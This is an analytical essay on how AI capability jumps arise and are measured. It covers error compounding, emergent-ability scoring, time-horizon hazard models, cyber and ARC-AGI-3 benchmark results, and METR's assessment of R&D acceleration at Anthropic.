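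People also speak of a discontinuity when models go from never completing a task to completing it often. I'll call this a threshold crossing. Users notice this kind of discontinuity most, because the program goes from useless to useful. It is also the least informative about the pace of progress, since even perfectly steady improvement often produces threshold crossings.

### How small errors add up

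Suppose a task has 100 steps, each step succeeds independently, and one failure ruins the attempt. If the chance of success per step is *q*, the agent completes the task with probability *q*¹⁰⁰. The table shows how this probability changes as the error rate per step repeatedly halves. The last column gives the number of steps the agent could complete half the time.

| Errors per step | Success on 100 steps | Length completed half the time |
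|---|---|---|
| 8% | 0.02% | 8 steps |
| 4% | 1.7% | 17 steps |
| 2% | 13% | 34 steps |
| 1% | 37% | 69 steps |
| 0.5% | 61% | 138 steps |
| 0.25% | 78% | 277 steps |

Halving an agent's error rate per step roughly doubles the length of the tasks it can complete half the time. If the error rate halved at regular intervals, the agent's progress would therefore form a straight line on a logarithmic chart like METR's. Its success rate on a 100-step task, however, would stay near zero for a while, climb quickly, and then level off.

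Small samples make the change look sharper. If a tester gives each version ten attempts, the version with 4% errors has a 16% chance of completing the task at least once, and the one with 2% errors has a 76% chance. One ordinary halving of the error rate is often enough for a tester to report that a model has done something for the first time.

Steps in real tasks differ in difficulty, and agents can notice and repair some of their mistakes. The relevant error rate is therefore the rate of unrepaired mistakes, which an agent can lower by getting better at checking its work, even if it makes as many mistakes as before.

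### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers debated a version of this question before agents became common. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. For example, GPT-3 models' scores on arithmetic with numbers of a few digits stayed close to zero up to a certain model size, then rose sharply. If abilities appear this way, researchers can't predict them from the performance of smaller models.

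Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the sharpness often comes from the scoring. Suppose an answer is five tokens long and counts only if every token is right. As accuracy per token rises from 50% to 70% to 90%, the share of fully correct answers rises from 3% to 17% to 59%. When they gave GPT-3 partial credit for nearly correct arithmetic, the improvement with model size looked smooth. They also found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two scoring rules, one of which required an exact match. They didn't claim that real jumps were impossible.

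Wei answered that for many tasks the strict score is the one people care about, since a sum is either right or wrong. This applies even more to agents, because someone who asks for a working program gets little from one that is 90% finished. A smooth measure is useful for forecasting, but the change in usefulness is still abrupt.

Later work found sudden gains that remain when the scoring changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) reported that performance on some tests stayed at chance until pretraining loss fell below a certain level, even with a continuous score. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell et al., 2024) found that fine-tuning on a task moves the point of emergence towards weaker models. So post-training can get a model past a threshold that it would otherwise have needed more pretraining to cross.

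The 2023 argument is still a good warning about strict scoring, but it doesn't show that every sharp rise has a smooth cause. Most of its original examples were single answers from models that used no tools.

### Ord's half-life

Ord applied similar arithmetic to agents. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute of a task, with minutes measured by how long a person would need. Statisticians call this chance the hazard rate. If it is constant, success falls exponentially with task length, as the number of atoms in a radioactive sample does:

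$$S(t)=2^{-t/T_{50}}$$

*S*(*t*) is the chance that an agent completes a task that takes a person time *t*, and *T*₅₀ is the 50% time horizon, which becomes the agent's half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work, so its 50% time horizon is one day, not two.

The model also predicts how much shorter tasks must be to achieve higher success rates. The 80% success horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. With horizons doubling every seven months, Ord calculated that 99% success on a task of a given length would come about four years after 50% success.

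Ord's evidence was METR's original data. The exponential curve fit the data about as well as METR's own curve, with one adjustable number instead of two. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had estimated horizons of 59 minutes at 50% success and 15 minutes at 80%. The ratio between them, 0.25, matched the exponential curve's prediction of 0.32 to within the error. A constant hazard would also be expected if long tasks are chains of subtasks and agents are poor at recovering from mistakes. He presented the fit as suggestive and asked for a formal test.

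People completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. If their chance of failing had been the same in every minute of a task, they would have completed about 0.4% of 12-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20%. Either people correct their mistakes better than AI agents do, or the average combined people of different abilities.

### Hamilton's test and Ord's change of mind

The formal test came from Hamilton (2026), who fitted a Weibull curve, a standard extension of the exponential one. It can be written as

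$$S(t)=2^{-(t/T_{50})^k}$$

With *k* = 1, this is the constant-hazard model. If *k* is below 1, the curve falls more slowly at long durations, as if an agent became less likely to fail the longer it had worked without failing.

The estimated *k* was significantly below 1 for every AI model. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepted this result and dropped the assumption of a constant hazard rate. He estimates *k* at about 0.6 for AI models and 0.37 for people. Newer models had about the same *k* as older ones and improved because their hazard rate was lower at every task length.

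The difference matters most for tasks far from the horizon:

| Task length, compared with the 50% horizon | Success if *k* = 1 | Success if *k* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 93% | 84% |
| Half | 71% | 63% |
| Equal | 50% | 50% |
| Twice | 25% | 35% |
| Four times | 6% | 20% |
| Eight times | 0.4% | 9% |

If an agent's horizon doubles three times, its success rate on tasks of the length in the bottom row rises from 0.4% to 50% under a constant hazard, but from 9% to 50% if *k* is 0.6. So on Hamilton's curve, there should usually be more warning before agents succeed at long tasks.

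With a lower *k*, the tasks an agent can do with high reliability are much shorter. By my arithmetic, an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours would be 99% reliable on tasks of almost nine minutes if *k* = 1, but on tasks of only about half a minute if *k* = 0.6. METR's curve fits slightly better than the Weibull and gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long, so Ord regards these extreme values as deeply uncertain.

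### Smooth averages from abrupt tasks

A hazard that declines across a whole set of tasks may not decline within any of them. Suppose half the tasks have a half-life of one hour and half have a half-life of eight hours, all with constant hazards. Average success falls from 100% to 71% as task length goes from zero to one hour, a relative loss of 29%. Between eight and nine hours it falls only from 25.2% to 23.0%, a relative loss of 9%, because the agent has by then failed almost all the harder tasks. Someone who saw only the averages would wrongly conclude that the agent becomes less likely to fail the longer it works on a task.

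Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025, and Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that it applies whenever an agent's success follows a Weibull curve with *k* below 1. A mixture of tasks with constant hazards could have produced exactly the same curve, and so could a mixture of tasks with rising hazards. More data of the same kind wouldn't show whether the hazard on individual tasks falls, stays constant or rises.

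Repeated runs of each task can distinguish between agents with the same average success rate. Two runs of the same task will both succeed 25% of the time if every task of a certain length has a 50% success rate, but 50% of the time if the agent always completes half of those tasks and never completes the others. Zhao used this agreement between runs to re-estimate *k* within tasks and found no clear evidence of a declining hazard for any model in METR's data. The estimates pointed to a rising hazard for all five frontier models in the older release. Most frontier models in the newer release showed the same pattern, but it disappeared when Zhao kept only the tasks on which METR had timed people.

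These estimates require strong assumptions, for instance that a one-hour task behaves like the first hour of a longer one. The paper is a recent preprint by one person, who used AI assistants for much of the mathematics and reports checking the proofs personally. I put more weight on its argument that Hamilton's curve can't show what happens inside a task than on its claim that the hazard rises.

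In METR's repeated runs, a model often either solves a task every time or fails it every time. In an analysis of METR's data that Zhao cites, all of a model's runs on a task had the same outcome 83% of the time, compared with about 60% expected under the analysis's independence assumption. A smooth horizon trend can therefore come largely from individual tasks going from nearly always failed to nearly always solved at different dates. Whether progress looks sudden depends partly on how many tasks one averages.

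### A 32-step network test

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has a benchmark close to the step example. It is a simulated attack on a company network with 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) give these results, each from ten attempts:

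| Model | Average steps completed | Complete runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | – | 6 of 10 |

Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the test, but the average number of steps completed rose much less sharply, from half of the total to about two thirds.

A rough calculation connects the average number of steps completed to the number of complete runs. If all steps were equally hard and each run ended at its first failure, an average of 16 steps would require 95.3% success per step, and an average of 22 would require 97.6%. The error rate would have halved, from 4.7% to 2.4%. At those rates, 22% and then 46% of runs would be completed. The recorded 0 and 3 out of 10 are both somewhat low but within the range of chance. Halving the error rate could therefore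 explain most of the change, although the real steps surely differ in difficulty.

Halving errors is equivalent to doubling task length. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February and announced Mythos Preview about two months later, on 7 April. In February, AISI had estimated that the length of cybersecurity tasks models could handle was doubling every 4.7 months. One doubling in about two months would also put Mythos Preview moderately above trend, but the comparison is loose because AISI based its estimate on a different set of shorter tasks, at 80% success.

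Ten attempts are also too few to rule out chance. If Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview had been equally capable, all three complete runs would still have come from Mythos Preview about 10% of the time. The later checkpoint's 6 out of 10 is not significantly better than 3 out of 10 either. The averages over steps are stronger evidence of improvement. The later checkpoint also completed a second simulated network, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

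On the shorter tasks, both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did much better than the February trend predicted. AISI said in May that it couldn't tell whether these results were an isolated break or the beginning of a faster trend. It had already shortened its estimate of the doubling time once, from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading developers, maintains that the cyber capabilities of current models follow a longstanding trend and were not an unexpected jump. Its members have a reason to prefer that description. Still, part of the disagreement is about which trend to use, since the two models exceeded the eight-month trend by more than they exceeded the 4.7-month one.

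Neither the simulated networks nor the shorter tasks include active defenders, so these scores don't show how the models would do against a well-protected company.

### ARC-AGI-3 since March

ARC-AGI-3 scores have shown one of the steepest rises of any agentic benchmark. The paper that introduced the benchmark, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), reports a best score of 0.50% at release. The table adds later results from ARC Prize's standard testing and gives the log-odds of each score.

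| Model | Date | Score | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.50% | −5.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | Spring | 0.43% | −5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | About 1 June | 1.5% | −4.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | By late July | 7.8% | −2.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 30.16% | −0.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 0.5 |

The GPT-5.5 figure comes from *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*, in which the blogger ddxgz quotes ARC Prize and also gives 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. The scores for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 are from ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* and *Claude Opus 5* (2026), and TNW reports Sol's score. With the memory features of OpenAI's own harness, Astra reached 99.9%.

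Progress was unusually fast in June and July, whether measured in percentage points or log-odds. Almost all of the percentage-point gain came from June onward. The rise in log-odds was more even, but still not steady. The best score gained about 1.1 log-odds in the roughly two months to the beginning of June, 3.3 in under two months to 24 July, and 1.4 in the six weeks after that.

The scoring rule in *ARC-AGI-3* exaggerates late gains. For each level of a game, it divides the number of actions a person needs by the number the model needs, and squares the result. A model that needs twice as many actions as a person gets 25% for the level, and one that needs five times as many gets 4%. Later levels also count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights rise from 1/15 for the first level to 5/15 for the last.

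Here is how an invented model would score if it improved in modest steps:

| Levels completed | Actions, compared with a person | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 4 times as many | 0.4% |
| 2 of 5 | 3 times as many | 2% |
| 3 of 5 | Twice as many | 10% |
| 4 of 5 | 1.5 times as many | 30% |
| 5 of 5 | The same | 100% |

The sequence closely resembles the real one, but the real models didn't necessarily improve this way. ARC Prize had expected an AI that could solve the games to waste many actions while exploring. Instead, it saw a "more binary-like pattern" in which a frontier model usually plays about as efficiently as a person once it understands how a game works. If so, the squared penalty explains less of the recent rise, and most of it came from models understanding more of the games.

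The count of solved games also points to a sudden gain. By the time Opus 5 was released, models had beaten six of the 25 public games, according to The Decoder, and ARC Prize reports that Opus 5 was the first to beat five of those six. The count therefore rose from one to six with a single release, and it does not include a squared penalty. But solving a game may require a chain of inferences that all have to be right, in which case gradual progress in reasoning would still make the count rise suddenly.

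The early scores are also not quite comparable with the later ones. Around the time it tested Opus 4.8, ARC Prize changed its default instructions to explicitly invite models to carry information forward between turns, and it didn't retest the six earlier models because of the cost. Memory matters a lot on this test, so the new wording may have helped. If ARC Prize kept using the new instructions, as it said it would, the change can't explain the rise from 1.5% to 62.7%.

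ARC Prize describes Astra as a "noticeable step-function change" in what frontier models can do. That fairly describes crossing a threshold on this benchmark, but it is harder to defend as a claim that Astra jumped above trend, because the test began in March and has no long trend for comparison. Epoch AI's index has a longer trend, which predicted a score of about 165, and Astra scored 167.

### What happens at the top of METR's scale

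METR designed its time horizon to avoid the flat stretches at the start and end of ordinary benchmark curves by using tasks of very different lengths. This works as long as the model still fails many of the tasks. If a model solves nearly all of them, its fitted success curve crosses 50% at a length longer than most of the tasks, so the estimate depends on a few results and on the assumed shape of the curve.

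The January 2026 version helped by raising the number of tasks that take eight hours or longer from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). But only five of its 228 tasks take 16 hours or longer, and none takes more than 30 hours.

In February, METR's time-horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was twice that for GPT-5.2, which had come out two months earlier, and many people took this as a sign of acceleration. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. That is nearly four doublings, or about 11 months of progress even at METR's faster doubling time of 88.6 days. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing one task could have changed an estimate of about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20.

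The choice of curve adds to the uncertainty. According to METR (2026), the fit is very sensitive to how a model does on the easiest tasks. A few failures on those tasks flatten the curve, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% horizon. A model could therefore appear to improve suddenly on long tasks partly because it failed a few short ones.

The ceiling can hide a jump just as easily. Suppose two models have true horizons of 40 and 200 hours, and each attempts five tasks that take a person 20 hours. If the hazard of failure is constant, the first model succeeds 71% of the time and the second 93%, so they complete an average of 3.5 and 4.7 tasks. A fivefold difference in horizon changes the result by only about one task. METR distrusts its own results above 16 hours, and near that limit it often can't distinguish a model that is on trend from one that is far above trend.

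AISI's shorter cyber tasks have the same limitation. Only six of them take eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. AISI can still calculate a time horizon, but only because it caps models at 2.5 million tokens per task. Without the cap, success rates are too high.

Even well below the ceiling, small differences between models mean little. In another note, METR staff (2026) warn against caring whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. They also report that time horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks. A model may therefore have long since crossed the threshold for one kind of work and still be far from it for another.

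### Why a jump doesn't identify its cause

A larger base model, more reinforcement learning and a better harness can all reduce errors per step. Crossing a threshold looks the same whichever of these changes caused it. On tasks with many steps, crossing one also tends to make the most recent change look the most important.

An agent that makes errors on 8% of steps would complete the same 100-step task only 0.02% of the time. Its developer might then pretrain a larger base model, add reinforcement learning, and finally improve the harness so that the agent can check its work. If each change halved the error rate, success would rise to 1.7%, then 13%, then 37%. The larger base would get credit for less than 2 points, reinforcement learning for 12 and the harness for 23, although each halved the error rate. If the changes came in the reverse order, the base model would get the 23 points. Anyone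 who tested only the last two versions would conclude that whichever change came last had made the task possible.

Measuring error rates or log-odds instead of completed tasks removes this distortion, but it doesn't show what caused a gain, because developers usually change several things between releases. OpenAI credits Astra to work "across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment", and publishes nothing that shows how much each contributed.

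The size and timing of a jump are also weak evidence of whether it came from pretraining or post-training. A new base model arrives all at once, while reinforcement learning can continue for months, but the public sees only releases. If a developer improves a model continuously and releases it every five months, the gains will still appear in five-month steps. AISI saw two versions of Mythos Preview within weeks of each other and remarked that capability jumps don't always require a new model release, but it didn't say what Anthropic had changed between them.

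Some jumps in score involve no additional training. OpenAI nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games by changing two memory settings. The model stayed the same, so the gain can be attributed to the settings. A new model's gain on the same official harness could still come partly from tools. *ARC-AGI-3* notes that a model could be using its developer's own tools, hidden behind the interface through which ARC Prize tests it. It also predicts that good ideas from outside harnesses will end up inside developers' products, as it says happened when chain-of-thought prompting developed into o1.

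Inference compute is easier to check because testers can hold it constant. AISI gave Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview the same limit of 100 million tokens on the 32-step test, so a larger allowance can't explain the difference between them. Both completed more steps as they used more tokens, and AISI expected Mythos Preview to keep improving beyond the limit. Mythos Preview might not have crossed the threshold with a lower limit, and an earlier model might have crossed it first with a higher one.

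Separating the effects of pretraining and post-training requires scores for models that combine the new base model with the old post-training, or the old base model with the new post-training, as in the invented two-by-two table. A spending limit alone is not enough. Developers may have such versions, but outsiders testing a finished model don't.

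## The Claude Mythos Preview jump and METR's inquiry at Anthropic

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic let METR examine many internal records that outsiders normally can't see, so METR could judge whether Anthropic's models were improving faster and, if so, why. Observers had been asking both questions since April, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which scored well above the trend of the company's earlier models.

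### One model and two slopes

Anthropic tracks its progress with the AECI, its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which includes internal benchmarks. In the system card for Mythos Preview (the document that accompanies a new model and describes its tests and risks), Anthropic fitted one trend to its models up to a chosen point and another to those from that point on. The result depended heavily on which point Anthropic chose.

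| Start of the later trend | Points a year before | Points a year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.3 |

A ratio of 4.3 would mean that in two months Anthropic made almost nine months of progress at the old pace. But the later slope in that row depends on little more than two models, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. If Mythos Preview had scored two points lower, the slope would have been about 12 points a year lower. In the row for Opus 4.5, where the later trend covers more than four months, the same change would have lowered the slope by only about 5 points a year.

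When Claude Opus 4.7 followed, Anthropic used a simpler comparison. It drew one line through its eight frontier models up to Opus 4.6 and measured how far the newer models were from that line. The line rose 13.6 points a year, a little less than the earlier estimates, perhaps because Anthropic had since updated the index. Opus 4.7 was about 1.0 point above the line, which Anthropic considered within the usual error. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it.

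At 13.6 points a year, 5.8 points is about five months of progress. This measures the jump better than either slope because it doesn't require extrapolating from a few months to a whole year. Epoch AI found a somewhat larger lead on cybersecurity benchmarks, putting Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of trend.

### Possible causes of the jump

Ryan Greenblatt suggested that Mythos Preview was a larger model with more or better pretraining, though he labelled this speculation. The result for Opus 4.7 gives his guess some indirect support. If Anthropic had found a generally better post-training method by April, Opus 4.7 should have benefited too, yet it stayed close to the old line. A larger base model used only for Mythos Preview would explain the difference. But Anthropic might also have given Mythos Preview more reinforcement learning, or finished most of its work on Opus 4.7 before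 a better method was ready.

Anthropic credited the gains it could identify to its human researchers rather than to help from AI, but it didn't explain what they had discovered. This is compatible with Greenblatt's guess about which stage of training the research had improved. The researchers could have found a better pretraining method, for instance, or a way to make a much larger model worth training.

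Ramez Naam and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, thought the jump was overstated. Their view was reasonable in April, because the jump was based on a single model. Epoch AI's 90% range for a new record on its own index in November extended about 6 points above the trend. If AECI scores vary by a similar amount, about one model in 20 would score that far above the trend by chance, and a series of nine models would include at least one such score more than a third of the time.

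If Claude Mythos Preview's jump was luck, later models should score closer to the earlier trend. Anthropic had later models that could test this, but it had not released the newest ones.

### Eleven weeks inside the company

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, and METR published their findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic showed the METR staff benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute, and measures of how efficient its pretraining and reinforcement learning had become. They also saw staff numbers, code output, spending on AI agents, and internal judgements about which employees had contributed to which advances.

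According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's inquiry took the equivalent of two and a half people working full-time, who held about 15 interviews. The interviews covered a wide range of topics, but not the most sensitive ones. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld data that it considered too sensitive.

METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work. Anthropic had an interest in the result. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that the company was planning to sell shares to the public later in November, and evidence of rapid progress may appeal to investors. However, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, points out that the METR team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration. METR had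 reasoned that research brings diminishing returns and depends on growing compute, so a marked acceleration would probably require an unusually large increase in something else.

In return for the access, Anthropic could remove any information that wasn't already public. METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose which depended on missing evidence. METR acknowledges that readers must therefore rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

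Full access would not have settled everything either. METR found that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

### How METR arrived at a doubling

METR's main measurement uses the AECI. From it, METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

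The ratio is almost the same as the one Anthropic got in April with the break at Opus 4.5, but METR had several more models to work with. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased ones, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4. Model 2 finished training in July, Model 3 between August and September, and Model 4 between September and October.

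The confidence interval reflects uncertainty in the scores under one method of analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that when METR tried other reasonable methods, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. An estimate of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration.

The estimate also dropped to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. In that case, 1.9 is an overestimate. METR's other possible explanation is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, so its scores understate its progress. If so, 1.4 may be too low for Anthropic.

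METR judges that, as of October 2026, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3. The judgement draws on all the evidence, including the AECI, the interviews and the material that Anthropic removed. Most but not all of the METR staff on the project shared it.

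The restriction to "well-specified tasks" matters because the AECI concentrates on work that a program or clear criteria can check, and METR is less sure how the acceleration carries over to broader, vaguer work. METR lists this as one reason the estimate could be too high. But it also found signs that growth in the AECI had sometimes understated growth in the models' practical effects, which would make the estimate too low.

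Anthropic's own estimates were slightly lower, at least in public. In its August risk report, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes the private version of the report, which METR was able to read. In it, Anthropic's central estimate was a speedup of just under two times. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered an overall speedup above two times plausible.

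METR calculated a ratio of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two". The difference mattered because Anthropic uses such estimates to decide when to take further precautions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but calls it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

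### What the finding about compute rules out

METR is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute, but compute could still contribute substantially to progress. If Anthropic's training compute had been growing threefold every year, for example, and kept growing at that rate, it could still produce a large part of each year's gains, but it couldn't explain why the gains had become larger.

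A rough calculation shows how different the two claims are. Suppose that growing compute produced a share *s* of the old pace, that it still adds the same number of points a year, and that its effect simply adds to that of everything else. If the whole pace is now 1.9 times what it was, everything else must have become faster by

$$\frac{1.9-s}{1-s}$$

and compute's share of the new pace is *s* / 1.9.

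| Compute's share of the old pace | Speed of everything else, compared with before | Compute's share of the new pace |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2.2 times | 13% |
| 50% | 2.8 times | 26% |
| 75% | 4.6 times | 39% |

The more past progress depended on compute, the more other improvements must have accelerated to produce a given overall gain, which is why METR had expected little acceleration. Mertens and colleagues attributed 80–90% of the performance differences between frontier models up to early 2025 to compute. If compute had accounted for the same share of Anthropic's earlier progress, everything else would now have to be improving 5.5 to 10 times as fast. It seems more likely that compute's share was smaller at Anthropic, whose recent models rely on the reasoning training that Mertens and colleagues left out.

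"Everything else" includes improvements to both pretraining and post-training. Anthropic may have found better pretraining data, a better architecture, more useful tasks for reinforcement learning or a more efficient training algorithm. None of these requires training compute to grow faster. METR saw efficiency figures for both stages, which could have shown where most of the acceleration occurred, but the public version does not break it down by stage.

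Anthropic could also have moved compute between training stages. If reinforcement learning starts as a small share of training compute, it can grow tenfold while the total less than doubles. If the total was already growing at least that fast, it wouldn't accelerate. METR's finding therefore doesn't rule out a rapid expansion of reinforcement learning. METR saw compute figures for separate parts of training, which may have influenced its judgement about causes, but those figures aren't public either.

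Greenblatt's guess about Mythos Preview is also compatible with steady growth in Anthropic's compute. If Anthropic released models of similar size for most of a year and then trained a much larger one, the larger model could produce a jump in capabilities.

The finding covers only the compute used for training. Developers also use a great deal of compute for experiments and for running AI agents that help their researchers. METR considered experiment compute separately, as a possible limit on future progress. If growth in these uses sped up, it could have contributed to the acceleration without showing up in the training figures.

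### The part played by AI assistance

METR attributes around 80% of the current acceleration to AI itself, with a lot of uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Taken literally, with the pace doubled, this means that AI assistance adds about 0.8 times the old pace and other causes add 0.2. AI assistance would then account for about 40% of Anthropic's present progress.

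METR does not apply this estimate to the start of the acceleration. It thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025 and that AI's contribution grew afterwards. This fits Anthropic's statement in April that human researchers were behind the gains in Mythos Preview, since a model announced that month came mostly from earlier work, when AI assistance was probably less useful.

Models help mostly by assisting human researchers. People at Anthropic told METR that models rarely advance the research entirely on their own, although METR saw signs that autonomous work would soon matter more.

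Employees give much higher figures for their own productivity. In informal Slack polls, they estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The Indian Express reports that this was twice their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence because staff put little effort into their answers and an individual's productivity gain isn't the same as the company's.

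Even if the employees were right, a twelvefold gain for individuals could easily produce only a twofold gain for the company. A project might take ten days, with five spent on a researcher's own work and five spent waiting for experiments to run. If AI makes the researcher 12 times as fast, the work takes less than half a day, but the wait still takes five. The whole project then takes about 5.4 days, which is 1.8 times as fast as before.

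Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, used code output to study the same question. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa assumed that each line was as useful and concise as before, applied several standard economic models, and found that coding agents alone must have more than doubled a researcher's output. The assumption is doubtful, since AI systems can write long-winded code with almost no effort from the person who asks for it. Others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

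None of this shows which training stage improved, because AI assistance can help with any of them. An engineer might use Claude both to filter pretraining data and to write checks for reinforcement learning tasks. So even if AI caused 80% of the acceleration, the capability gains could be split in any proportion between pretraining and post-training.

### One jump or a faster pace

With Mythos Preview as the only data point, a one-time jump is hard to tell apart from a lasting change of pace. The old trend was 13.6 points a year. If progress had become 1.9 times as fast in October 2025, models would have gained an extra 12 points a year and been about 6 points above the old trend by April 2026. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it, which is about what one would expect from the first frontier model to benefit fully from a faster pace that had begun six months earlier.

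The two possibilities lead to different scores later in the year:

| Points above the old trend | April 2026 | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One jump of 5.8 points, then the old pace | 5.8 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| 1.9 times the old pace from October 2025 | 6 | 9 | 12 |

According to thezvi, the scores of the unreleased internal models don't fit the interpretation that Mythos Preview was a one-time jump and the pace otherwise stayed the same, though the public models alone still allow it.

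The successive estimates are evidence against a single jump. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 put the acceleration at 1.7, and METR got 1.9 when it added the newer unreleased models. If there had been only one jump, the estimate should have fallen over time, because the same 5.8 points would be spread over a longer period. After a full year, a jump of that size would make the average pace only about 1.4 times the old one, just below the lower bound of METR's confidence interval, 1.5.

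This is fairly good but not conclusive evidence against a single jump. The difference between 1.7 and 1.9 is small compared with the width of the interval, and some of METR's alternative analyses gave ratios well below 1.4. The calculation also combines the trend Anthropic used in April with METR's later ratio, which may come from a slightly different version of the index. With so few models, several separate jumps within a year, each with its own cause, would look much like a steadily faster pace.

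METR looked for obstacles that might soon slow Anthropic down, and found no sign that ideas, training compute, experiment compute or data would become a serious one within the next 12 months. It is not confident about this, because its understanding of the possible obstacles changed several times as it received more detailed information. Anthropic also removed METR's analysis of these obstacles, so outsiders can't assess it.

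### Whether Anthropic was catching up

nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running series of comments on the forum LessWrong, proposed a different explanation in November 2026. As Epoch AI found, the frontier as a whole sped up in 2024, around the time reasoning models arrived. But nostalgebraist points out that this acceleration came from OpenAI's models, which then led the field for a while. Anthropic's models showed no such change in 2024. Their acceleration came in late 2025, was about as large, and is visible on Epoch AI's ordinary index without any internal data.

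Each company seems to have doubled its pace once, at different times. If AI assistance had caused a second acceleration on top of the first, the frontier should now be moving about four times as fast as before 2024, and it isn't. nostalgebraist therefore asks why large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning shouldn't explain Anthropic's acceleration, with the effect arriving about a year later than at OpenAI.

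This explanation fits several of METR's results. It would account for the drop from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR included other developers, because a company that is catching up speeds up more than the field does. METR also lists an unusually low growth rate at Anthropic between 2023 and 2025 as a reason its estimate might be too high. The finding about compute is consistent with the explanation too, since reinforcement learning could still have expanded rapidly.

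There are also reasons to doubt nostalgebraist's explanation. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which could reason at length, in February 2025, about eight months before the acceleration began. The explanation requires Anthropic to have expanded reinforcement learning much further only later. That may have happened, but no public figures show it. METR had access to Anthropic's reinforcement learning data and still concluded that AI assistance caused most of the current acceleration. METR is unlikely to have overlooked a large expansion in those data, although it may have misjudged the expansion's importance.

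The two explanations differ more about 2026 than about 2025. METR accepts that causes other than AI assistance were important when the acceleration began, and late reasoning training could be one of them. If late reasoning training was the main cause throughout, Anthropic's pace should stay at its new level or slow as the expansion of reinforcement learning runs out. If AI assistance has taken over as the main cause, the pace should keep increasing as the models become better assistants. METR reports that some growth rates have recently risen further, which favours its explanation, but the published evidence is too limited to show how much.

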